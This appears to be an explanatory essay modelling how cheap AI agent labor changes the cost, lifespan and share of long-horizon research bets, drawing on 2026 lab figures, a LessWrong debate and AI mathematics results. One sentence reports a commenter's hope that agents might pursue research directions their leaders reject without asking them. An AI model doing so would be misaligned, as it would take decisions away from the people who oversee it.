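# Does abundant AI research labor make long-horizon research bets cheaper or rarer?

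## The question and the terms it turns on

AI research includes questions that take days to answer and questions that take years. Until recently, people did nearly all the work on both. In 2026, the leading AI companies give much of it to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. An agent takes a task in words, writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. One researcher can run a dozen at once. Observers disagree about how this abundant labor affects the slow questions. It might let laboratories keep working on more of them, or it might lead laboratories to take on so much quick work that they have less time for slow work.

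### Probes and long-horizon bets

Here are two hypothetical projects at the same laboratory. In the first, an engineer wants to choose a new model's learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. She trains eight small versions of the model overnight, each at a different rate, and compares them the next day. She has her answer after two days and stops.

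Her colleague has a larger idea. He thinks a new learning method would let models keep learning from what they encounter in use, without forgetting what they learned before. For six months his code barely runs. For another year his method loses to the standard one on every test, which proves little, because many people have spent years tuning the standard one. Part of his theory turns out to be wrong, and he has to rework it. Nobody can say whether the idea works until near the end of the second year, when he trains a model large enough for a difference to show.

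The tuning experiment is a *probe*, a short, cheap test of whether an idea is worth pursuing. The new method is a *research direction*, a line of work on one question or approach, made up of many experiments or arguments. It is also a *long-horizon bet*, because it needs sustained investment before it shows whether it works. A project can take a long time without being a long-horizon bet. If a two-day test reliably predicted whether the new method would succeed, the project might still take two years, but the laboratory could run the test before paying for them, so the funding would no longer be a bet.

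A long-horizon bet also contains probes, often hundreds. The colleague runs one most weeks, to check a piece of code or to compare two variants of his method. None settles his main question. If agents make probes cheaper, they lower the costs of both his project and the engineer's, so it is not obvious in advance which gains more.

### The worry and the counterargument

Suppose agents cut the cost of a probe to a tenth. A laboratory that could once test five quick ideas in a week can now test fifty, and a few will show a gain within that week. The colleague with the long-term project needs the same chips and attention, but he can promise no results until the year after next. The worry is that managers who compare his request with a queue of quick wins will refuse it more often than they used to, or will cancel the project after its first bad quarter. Nikola Jurkovic raised a similar concern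 in a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), saying that if a laboratory's leaders do not respect a long-term bet, its AI agents are unlikely to pursue it.

According to the counterargument, slow projects often end because people leave, as when a student graduates or the one engineer who understands the code takes another job. Agents have no careers to protect, so a laboratory could leave ten of them working on the new learning method for two years and check on them occasionally. Cheap experiments would also show sooner whether the method works. Vladimir_Nesov adds that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, can direct future AI researchers, so people have reason to begin work that they cannot finish themselves.

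### Cost, number and share

"Cheaper" and "rarer" are not opposites, and a good part of the dispute can dissolve once one asks what each word refers to. There are three quantities here. One is the cost of a single bet, meaning what the laboratory spends in a year to keep it going. Another is the number of bets alive at the same time. The last is the share of all research resources that goes to such bets. If c is the yearly cost of one bet, n the number of bets and R the laboratory's whole research budget, then the share is

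s = n × c / R

Here are some invented laboratories, with money in millions of dollars a year.

| Laboratory | Cost of one bet | Bets alive | Spent on bets | Whole budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 4 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Cheaper bets, same budget | 5 | 6 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Cheaper bets, doubled budget | 5 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Dearer bets, same budget | 15 | 3 | 45 | 100 | 45% |

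In the laboratory with the same budget and cheaper bets, each bet costs half what it did and two more are under way, but the share of the budget spent on bets has dropped from 40 to 30 percent. Both camps could cite this laboratory as evidence. To hold the share at 40 percent, it would have had to run eight bets instead of six. In general, when the budget is fixed, the share falls whenever the number of bets grows by a smaller factor than the cost of each one shrinks. The share falls even more easily when the budget grows. The laboratory that doubled its budget spends more on bets than before and runs more than twice as many, but gives them only a quarter of its money. The share can also rise while bets become more expensive and fewer.

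Which one should a reader care about? That depends on the fear. Someone who wants at least one slow idea to succeed should count bets. If each has a 10 percent chance and the chances are independent, four bets give a 34 percent chance of at least one success and six give 47 percent, so the laboratory with the shrunken share has improved its odds. (This assumes that the two added bets are as good as the first four, which they may not be.)

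For someone who thinks of research as a race, the relevant measure is the share of research that goes to long-horizon bets. Lucas Teixeira argued along these lines in the discussion under Vladimir_Nesov's post. He said that the speed of alignment research matters relative to the speed of work on raw capability, since finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if a catastrophic system arrives even sooner. For a researcher outside the big companies, the cost of one bet may be almost all that matters. The commenter johnswentworth pointed out in the same discussion that such a researcher can use publicly sold models on their own agenda, whether or not any laboratory's leaders care for it.

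A share also depends on which resource is counted. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Safety work took about 12 percent of the computing power behind research that AI itself carried out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Changing the denominator therefore doubled safety's share. Anthropic also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted. Safety research is a different category from long-horizon research, and the shares of safety and other work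 don't show how much of either is slow.

### How much AI research labor there is

*AI research labor* is research that AI agents do: reading, proposing, coding, running experiments, interpreting and writing. Almost all the published figures on its scale come from the companies that use it.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. "Leads" is the term for AL4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and it means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Claude's share rose steeply, from below 1 percent in February according to Mint, or from 1 percent in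 March according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

A count of agents may give one doing an hour of routine coding the same weight as one working on a hard problem, so it should not be read as a count of researchers. Anthropic derived the 26 percent figure from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, the company concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI systems judge work that AI systems produced.

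A narrower measure is hours worked. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The newest figures come from its follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents succeeded unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with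 the kind of work, from 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run to 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI warned that success rates may have improved partly because researchers chose different tasks to delegate. Researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's recent models.

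One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a finding that staff told METR the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part. This is very different from a laboratory leaving agents to work alone on a slow problem for two years. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.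 In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### Cheap labor is not free labor

*Inference compute* is the computing power that a laboratory uses to run its agents, which need it for every line they read or write. *Experiment compute* is the computing power for the experiments that researchers or agents design. Both use the same kind of chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips that wants more agents must take capacity from something else, perhaps from the experiments those agents were supposed to run.

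The engineer's tuning experiment uses both inference compute and experiment compute. An agent might write her script in ten minutes, using a small fraction of one chip's daily capacity, but the eight training runs still occupy eight chips overnight. A second agent would save her almost no time, while eight more chips would let her test eight more rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of compute as separate inputs to better algorithms. Either can become a bottleneck if it is a strong complement to the models' capabilities, meaning that more capable models are of little use without more of it.

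OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62 percent in a month, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, both at the rates it charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) defines an agent workday as eight hours of continuous work, so dividing $2,400 by 5.7 workdays gives about $420 per agent workday. This estimate is rough, because the dollar figure is a median while the number of workdays may be a mean, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices. At that rate, ten agents working eight hours every day on the new learning method would use about $3 million worth of inference over two years, before the colleague paid for any experiments.

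OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The trades were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what researchers would actually give up, but they suggest that researchers already weigh agents against compute.

Paying customers compete for the same capacity. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure model use, was growing much faster than supply. If that is right, an agent that spends two years on a slow direction uses chips that somebody else would rent. The laboratories do not disclose how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and agents,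 and Cunningham and colleagues count this among the biggest unknowns in the field.

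## What it costs to keep a research direction alive

Without those figures, nobody outside the laboratories can add up what a slow direction costs them. A small model can still show which parts of the cost matter, and how far each has to move before a laboratory gives up. The yearly cost of one bet, c, splits into

c = labor + compute + evaluation

Labor here includes both people and agents, and compute means the compute used to run experiments. *Evaluation* means judging whether a result is right and whether the direction deserves more investment. It takes hours from the few people who can do it.

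These prices should include the value of the alternatives a laboratory gives up. If it cannot get more chips this year, the invoice price understates what a chip costs. The right figure is the *shadow price of compute*, which is the value of one more unit of compute in its best alternative use. If a chip rents for $3 an hour but would produce $6 an hour of value in another project, using it for the bet costs $6 an hour.

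### When to stop

Suppose the colleague's new learning method either works or doesn't, and the laboratory puts the probability that it works at p. If it works, success arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the chance of success in any one week is about λ/52. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years, though the actual wait might be a month or six years. A method that doesn't work never succeeds. Success yields a one-time value of V and ends the project.

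Another week of work costs c/52. It brings success with a probability of about p × λ/52, and success is worth V. The week is therefore worth its cost as long as

p × λ × V ≥ c

or, rearranged, as long as p is at least c/(λV). That fraction is the *stopping threshold*, the probability of eventual success below which going on costs more than the laboratory can expect back.

Looking only one week ahead does no harm here, although it would be shortsighted in many other problems. A week without success can only make the method look worse, so if this week isn't worth paying for, no later week will be.

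Halac, Kartik and Liu derive the same threshold for the same kind of project in *Contests for Experimentation* (2015). They build on the model in Keller, Rady and Cripps's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2004). The "bandit" is a slot machine that either pays out after a random wait or never pays, and the player has to decide how long to keep playing.

### What silence does to the odds

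The longer a research direction goes without a success, the less likely it is to work. Suppose 100 directions look equally promising at the start and 20 of them would work. With λ at 0.5, about 8 of those 20 succeed within a year. That leaves 92 directions without a success, of which 12 would work, so the probability that any one of them would work has fallen from 20 to about 13 percent.

In general, a fraction e^(−λt) of the good directions is still silent after t years, where e is about 2.718, and so are all the bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives the odds that a silent direction is good (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't):

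odds after t silent years = p/(1 − p) × e^(−λt)

The laboratory stops when these odds fall to the odds at the threshold, which are c/(λV − c). Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the life of a bet that never succeeds:

T = (1/λ) × ln[ p/(1 − p) × (λV − c)/c ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is less than 1, the laboratory should not start at all.

Because of the logarithm, when c is already small compared with λV, each further halving of c adds roughly the same amount of time to a bet's life, about 1.4 years when λ is 0.5. When c is so high that the threshold is just below p, a small change in cost can double the bet's life or end it.

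A laboratory that follows this rule perfectly will still abandon some methods that work. Keller and colleagues note that such mistakes are a familiar property of models of this type and become less likely as the reward from the safe alternative shrinks. The chance that a good direction succeeds before the laboratory drops it is 1 − e^(−λT), which is often a better guide than the number of years.

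### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. Let p be 0.2, λ 0.5 and V $20 million, so λV is $10 million a year. The first bet needs a lot of compute. The second is a theory project that needs compute only to run its agents. Costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Bet and prices | Labor | Compute | Evaluation | c | Threshold | Life in years | Chance that a good direction succeeds in time |
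|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-heavy, old prices | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 16.0% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Compute-heavy, labor at a tenth | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 10.6% | 1.49 | 53% |
| Compute-heavy, labor at a tenth, compute doubled | 0.06 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.86 | 18.6% | 0.18 | 9% |
| Theory, old prices | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.0% | 2.40 | 70% |
| Theory, labor at a tenth | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.6% | 5.47 | 93% |

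At the old prices, the compute-heavy bet starts at 20 percent, just above the threshold of 16 percent, and the laboratory drops it after six and a half months without results. When labor costs a tenth as much, the threshold falls and the laboratory waits about a year and a half, as the optimists expect.

If the shadow price of compute also doubles, the laboratory gives up after about nine weeks, much sooner than when it paid people in full, even though labor is still almost free. A method that works then has a 9 percent chance of showing it before the laboratory gives up, down from 24 percent before labor became cheaper and compute more expensive.

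The theory bet lengthens from 2.4 to about 5.5 years, because labor was most of its cost. At that point the laboratory would drop very few good theories, so further cuts in the price of labor could hardly improve its chances.

The comparison gives a general condition. If λ, V and p stay put, cheap labor comes with shorter-lived bets whenever

rise in compute cost + rise in evaluation cost > labor saved

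In the compute-heavy bet, the laboratory saves $0.54 million a year on labor, and its old compute bill was $0.8 million. If the cost of evaluation stays the same, a rise of about 68 percent in the price of compute cancels the saving, and any larger rise makes the bet shorter-lived than it was before. The laboratory would not start the bet once compute reached a little under 2.2 times its old price. If the cost of evaluation doubled, a 43 percent rise in the price of compute would cancel the saving.

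How much cheaper labor helps depends on the size of the compute bill relative to the labor bill. If a direction spends ten times as much on compute as on labor, a 9 percent rise in the price of compute cancels the saving from a 90 percent cut in the price of labor. For the theory project, evaluation would have to become more than six times as expensive to cancel the saving.

The table overstates the benefit of cheap labor because it holds the price of agents steady while the price of compute doubles, even though agents also run on chips. If the whole $0.06 million is inference compute, it doubles to $0.12 million, and the compute-heavy bet lasts about five weeks instead of nine. The theory bet then lasts about 4.8 years instead of 5.5, still twice as long as at the old prices. The price of compute might rise because agents propose more experiments than a fixed stock of chips can run, but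 the model takes that price as given.

### Faster work is a different change from cheaper work

So far, agents have changed only prices. They may also raise λ, in which case how long a bet lasts would be a poor measure of a laboratory's patience.

Suppose agents carry out the same experiments in half the time. The compute-heavy bet's λ doubles to 1, but it also uses twice as much of everything in a year, so c doubles to $3.2 million. The threshold is still 16 percent. The laboratory gives up after 0.27 years instead of 0.54, having done the same work with the same 24 percent chance of finding a method that works. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that, without a breakthrough, the total amount of experimentation depends only on the beliefs at which it begins and ends, regardless of its speed.

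If agents instead choose better experiments, λ rises while c stays at $1.6 million a year. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 lengthens the bet's life from 0.54 to 1.06 years, but raising it to 2 shortens the life to 0.90 years, and raising it to 4 shortens it to 0.63. The chance that a good direction succeeds in time rises with each doubling, from 24 percent to 65, 83 and then 92 percent.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) finds the same hump, with λ standing for a researcher's ability. An abler researcher gets more out of each period of work, which is a reason to keep going. But her failures are also stronger evidence against the project, since she would probably have succeeded by now if it were any good. Depending on which effect is larger, the laboratory should give her more or less time than a less able researcher.

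If laboratories now drop research directions after two months instead of six, they might be learning in two months what used to take six. The shorter time alone would therefore not support the worry that long-horizon research is being crowded out. We would also need to know how much relevant evidence the laboratories gathered before they stopped.

### Bets with a silent first phase

In the model so far, a good direction can succeed in its first week. Many long-horizon bets can't, including the colleague's. Suppose a bet cannot succeed before year m, even if the idea is good. Good and bad directions then look the same until year m, so a lack of results before then doesn't change p or give the laboratory a new reason to stop. If prices don't change either, the laboratory makes a single choice at the start, whether to pay for all m years.

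With m at 3, the compute-heavy bet costs $4.8 million before it can produce any results. Cheap labor cuts that to $3.18 million. Whether that is enough to keep the bet alive depends on what happens in year three.

In the most favorable case, a test at the end of the third year shows whether the method works, at no extra cost. The bet's expected payoff is then 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million. The laboratory should refuse the bet at the old prices but accept it with cheap labor, for an expected gain of $0.82 million. If the price of compute then rises by more than about 34 percent, the laboratory should refuse again. A 34 percent rise would still leave the bet cheaper than it was at the old prices, so this silent bet is more fragile than the earlier arithmetic suggested.

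In a harder and perhaps more common case, success becomes possible only after three years of payments, and then comes at the usual rate of 0.5 a year. At that point the laboratory holds the ordinary compute-heavy bet. With cheap labor, that bet has a 10.5 percent chance of paying $20 million, for an expected payoff of $2.10 million, and runs for 1.4 years on average at a cost of $1.49 million. The difference is about $0.6 million, far too little to justify $3.18 million of preparation. For the whole project to be worthwhile, V would have to be about $59 million at the old prices or $39 million with cheap labor, which is a third lower but still nearly twice the assumed payoff.

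Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects that incur costs from the start but yield benefits only at completion. The silent bet with a decisive test is such a project. The paper shows that a funder that must decide once and for all should go ahead only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost to completion.

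They were mainly interested, though, in projects that reveal something at every stage. The funder can stop such a project when its prospects worsen, which makes it worth starting projects that look poor on average. They assume that the final benefit follows a bell curve whose spread narrows in proportion to the remaining cost. If the remaining cost is $1 million and the spread (the standard deviation) is also $1 million, then under their rule the funder should continue even when the expected benefit is only about $0.3 million. Once the spread exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. A silent phase removes this advantage because the funder learns nothing it could act on.

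An early test that did reveal something could therefore be worth a great deal. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $1 billion, so an investor would lose $1 million on average. An experiment has a one-in-ten chance of good news, which would raise the probability of success to 10 percent, while bad news would lower it to zero. The investor pays the $11 million only after good news, when the venture is worth $100 million on average, for an average gain of $89 million. A one-in-ten chance of that gain makes the experiment worth up to $8.9 million, whereas an experiment that left the probability unchanged would add nothing.

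By the same reasoning, a test that showed in advance whether the colleague's method works would be worth up to $3.04 million at the old prices, because the laboratory would spend the $4.8 million only in the one case in five where it does. If agents could devise such a test, that would help him more than writing his code for free, but running even a thousand probes would not help him if the results didn't distinguish a good method from a bad one.

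A laboratory can also mismanage a silent phase in two ways. The first is to treat silence as failure. A manager who applied the ordinary formula from the first day would cancel the compute-heavy bet after 0.54 years, or after about a year and a half with cheap labor, in both cases before the method could have succeeded. The second is to count money already spent when deciding whether to continue. In the case with a decisive test, suppose the laboratory begins with cheap labor and the price of compute doubles after one year. A new bet of this kind would now cost $5.58 million, so the laboratory would not start one. But the remaining two years of the existing bet would cost $3.72 million against an expected payoff of $4 million, so on these numbers the laboratory should finish it.

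In practice nobody knows m exactly, and most projects give some sign of how they are going before they finish. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* models a project with two stages. A good project tends to pass the first stage sooner than a bad one, and only a good project can pass the second. A long wait for the first milestone is therefore a bad sign, though a weaker one than a long wait for final success in a project with only one test. The colleague's broken code in month five may be this weaker kind of evidence against his method if sound methods tend to produce working code sooner, but it isn't evidence if all new methods take that long.

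### What the model leaves out

Discounting, or counting later money for less, matters only for some bets. In the basic model, each week's cost and chance of success fall in the same week, so discounting shrinks both equally. Halac and colleagues point out that the discount factor drops out of their stopping time for this reason. It stays in when a bet has a silent phase, because the costs come years before the payoff. For the three-year bet with cheap labor and a decisive test, the expected gain falls from $0.82 million to about $0.22 million at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and disappears at 15 percent.

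Discounting also matters if a success brings continuing income. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a good risky project pays repeatedly, and the alternative is a safe project with a known income. Suppose the safe project brings $1 million a year and a good risky one brings $4 million on average, again with a λ of 0.5. A manager who considers only next month's income drops the risky project once the probability that it is good falls below 25 percent. A manager who looks ahead, with a 10 percent discount rate, continues until that probability falls to about 5 percent, because a single success would reveal a lasting source of income. A new learning method that improves every later model is closer to this case than to a single payment of V, so a manager using the one-payment model may give up on it too early.

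Competing laboratories can give up on a research direction sooner than cooperating ones. In the same numerical example, two laboratories that pooled their interests would continue until the probability fell to about 3 percent. If each acts in its own interest and can see the other's results, each prefers to let the other run the experiments. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all players follow the same strategy, both laboratories stop at 5 percent. Keller and colleagues find that the players in this equilibrium do no more experimentation in total than a single player would.

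In a race for a single prize, by contrast, a laboratory gains nothing from a rival's success. Halac and colleagues show that when everyone learns of a success at once and the winner takes everything, the number of contestants doesn't affect the chance that somebody succeeds. With more contestants, each gives up sooner. If four laboratories all made the compute-heavy bet at the old prices for a prize of $20 million, each would quit after about seven weeks, and together they would have the same 5 percent chance of success as one laboratory working for six and a half months. If they kept their successes secret, they would quit even earlier, because each would worry that another had already won.

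The model also assumes that whoever pays for the work can see it. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) studies an investor who learns about a venture by funding it but cannot be sure that the entrepreneur spends the money on the project. The cost of keeping the entrepreneur honest can lead the investor to stop funding too early, though monitoring reduces the problem. In their contracts paper, Halac and colleagues find that an employer who can observe neither effort nor ability typically cuts off less able researchers too soon, whereas one who could observe either would let everyone work for the right length of time. A laboratory may therefore abandon a direction early even when labor and compute are cheap, because it can't tell bad luck from poor work.

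The model also takes p as known. If the laboratory had put it at 15 percent instead of 20, it would never have started the compute-heavy bet at the old prices. At 25 percent it would have kept the bet going for more than a year. Experts are unlikely to judge such differences well. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the start-ups' eventual performance was 0.1, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Start-ups aren't research directions, and the scores covered only deals that the firm had chosen to fund, which probably weakens the correlation. Still, an error of five percentage points seems easy to make, and at the old prices it matters more than many of the cost changes in the table. With cheap labor the same bet would last about 0.8 years at 15 percent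 and 2.1 years at 25, so a wrong guess would still waste time but would no longer keep the laboratory from trying.

Finally, a failed direction can still produce useful code, a dataset or the knowledge that an approach doesn't work. If a year of work produces side benefits worth b to other projects, the laboratory should subtract b from c, which lowers the threshold to (c − b)/(λV). With a modest $0.3 million of such benefits a year, the compute-heavy bet at the old prices lasts about 1.03 years instead of 0.54, provided that whoever decides on the funding counts benefits to other projects.

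## What cheap labor can keep going

In the worked example, cutting the price of labor to a tenth more than doubled how long the theory bet lasted. The example changed only prices, but agents also differ from people in how they join, leave and return to a project, and that could matter as much as what they cost.

### Turnover, pauses and neglected questions

Suppose people in the colleague's job stay for four years on average and leave at a steady rate. The chance that he is still there is about 61 percent after two years and 29 percent after five. His successor might need six months to understand the code. At the old prices, those months would cost $0.3 million in labor with no chance of a success, which is enough to end a project that was barely worth continuing.

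AI agents don't resign, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a two-year project would pass through several models, each starting from the files the last one left. The person who asked for the work may still leave. If nobody else believes in his method, his manager can switch off ten agents in a minute, which is much easier than finding new posts for ten people.

Good files would also let a laboratory pause a project instead of ending it. When a human team stops for a year, its members take on other work and forget details, but agents can start again from the saved code, data and notes. At the rough price of $420 per agent workday that follows from OpenAI's figures, five workdays of reading cost about $2,100. Under the stopping rule, the odds of success fall only while somebody works without success, so a project paused for a year is as promising as before. If the price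 of compute doubled, a laboratory could pause the compute-heavy bet until chips became cheaper.

Saved files help only if they contain what the next agent needs, including which attempts failed and why. After a year's pause, the new learning method would also have to beat a standard method that other people had spent that year improving.

Abundant AI labor could also let laboratories study questions that nobody works on. Many of these questions don't justify a year of a specialist's career, but a laboratory might well spend $300 on each. That pays for an exploratory first attempt, which keeps a research direction going only if somebody follows up on what the agent finds.

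### Starting work for agents to finish

Vladimir_Nesov argued in April 2025 that long-term research is worth starting even if powerful AI arrives before people can finish it. At the time, some researchers who expected powerful AI within a few years wondered whether theory that needs decades was still worth their time. Once capable AI researchers exist, he argued, somebody will have to direct them, and people can do that well only along lines that people already understand. Without a half-finished agenda to hand over, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what matters.

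He mainly means agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, and decision theory, the study of how such systems should choose. Work on understanding or restraining today's language models may be useful soon, so the case for it depends less on this argument.

The argument can be written as a condition. A year of such work is worthwhile if

q × g × V > A

Here q is the probability that agents later take up the direction, and g is how much this year's work raises their chance of success. V is again the value of success, and A is the value of the best other use of the year. If q is 30 percent and g is 5 percentage points, the year's work is worth 1.5 percent of V.

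Nikola Jurkovic's warning about laboratory leaders concerns q. He notes that even if the leaders defer to AI agents, the agents would still have to choose a given research direction. He concludes that researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their direction would help, because otherwise agents will probably never continue it. He sees some hope that agents will recognize the value of an unpopular direction and persuade the leaders, or have enough freedom to pursue it without asking.

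The answer from johnswentworth, that outsiders can use publicly sold models, holds only while companies sell them. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought companies might stop selling their best models to the public once these became too dangerous in the wrong hands, or might sell them only to large, vetted customers. He added that if progress speeds up, even a 90-day lag could leave outsiders with a much weaker model.

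Charbel-Raphaël's objection concerns A and rests on opportunity cost. He argues that if little time is left, every hour spent on deep theory is taken from testing current models or from policy. He guesses that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten. He also questions g, which would be negative if a flawed agenda led later agents in the wrong direction.

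He gives no calculation for the factor of ten. A also differs from person to person, since a good decision theorist may be a mediocre policy adviser. Abundant agents could raise or lower A. If agents take over the testing of current models, an hour of human testing is worth less, so people give up less by working on theory instead. If agents need people to check their work, as the reading backlog at Anthropic suggests, people give up more by spending an hour away from checking.

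Jurkovic also recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. That is sensible if labor will soon cost a tenth as much, but it means that expecting cheap labor can make some long-horizon bets rarer before the labor arrives.

Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, says the most important things to prepare for a handover are a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work. Mathematicians already have a way to verify approaches to many of their questions.

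### Mathematics as a trial

A proof needs no experiment compute, so a research direction in pure mathematics needs little beyond the agents and the effort of checking their work. A computer can do part of the checking if somebody writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. If cheap labor can keep slow directions going in any field, it should be able to in pure mathematics.

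Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test built on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists 1,217 of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones. Five AI models each made one attempt at every problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none.

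Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often with more money. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* estimates that the original test cost about $10,000 per solved problem.

In their list of results, the 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, roughly 2 percent of the total. Astra solved two of the problems in ten out of ten attempts and three others in four out of ten. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after all 172 attempts. If success had been mostly luck, it would have been spread over more problems. For most of the list, trying again did not help. But these were repeated attempts, not one long effort in which each agent built on the failures of the last.

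One of the five is a problem from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He asked whether the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. One attempt took 27 hours and cost $405, another took 84 hours and cost $1,384, and the two disproofs appear to be essentially the same. Evidently, a question can stay open for 95 years even if it needs far less work than that, and for Astra this problem was closer to a probe than to a long-horizon bet.

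OpenAI has published far more results of its own. It announced on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

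Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 groups of results and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per group.

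Mathematicians have confirmed only part of this. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results came with a full Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

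*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the share of results with a Lean proof was still about 42 percent at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean.

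Even a Lean check can mislead a reader. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always behave well. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. But an agent that resumed a paused project from that paper would have started from an argument that the computer had never checked.

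### Persistence or a sweep

According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Sutherland regards that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. If it is true, the release came from thousands of short attempts, about 9% of which led to something that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

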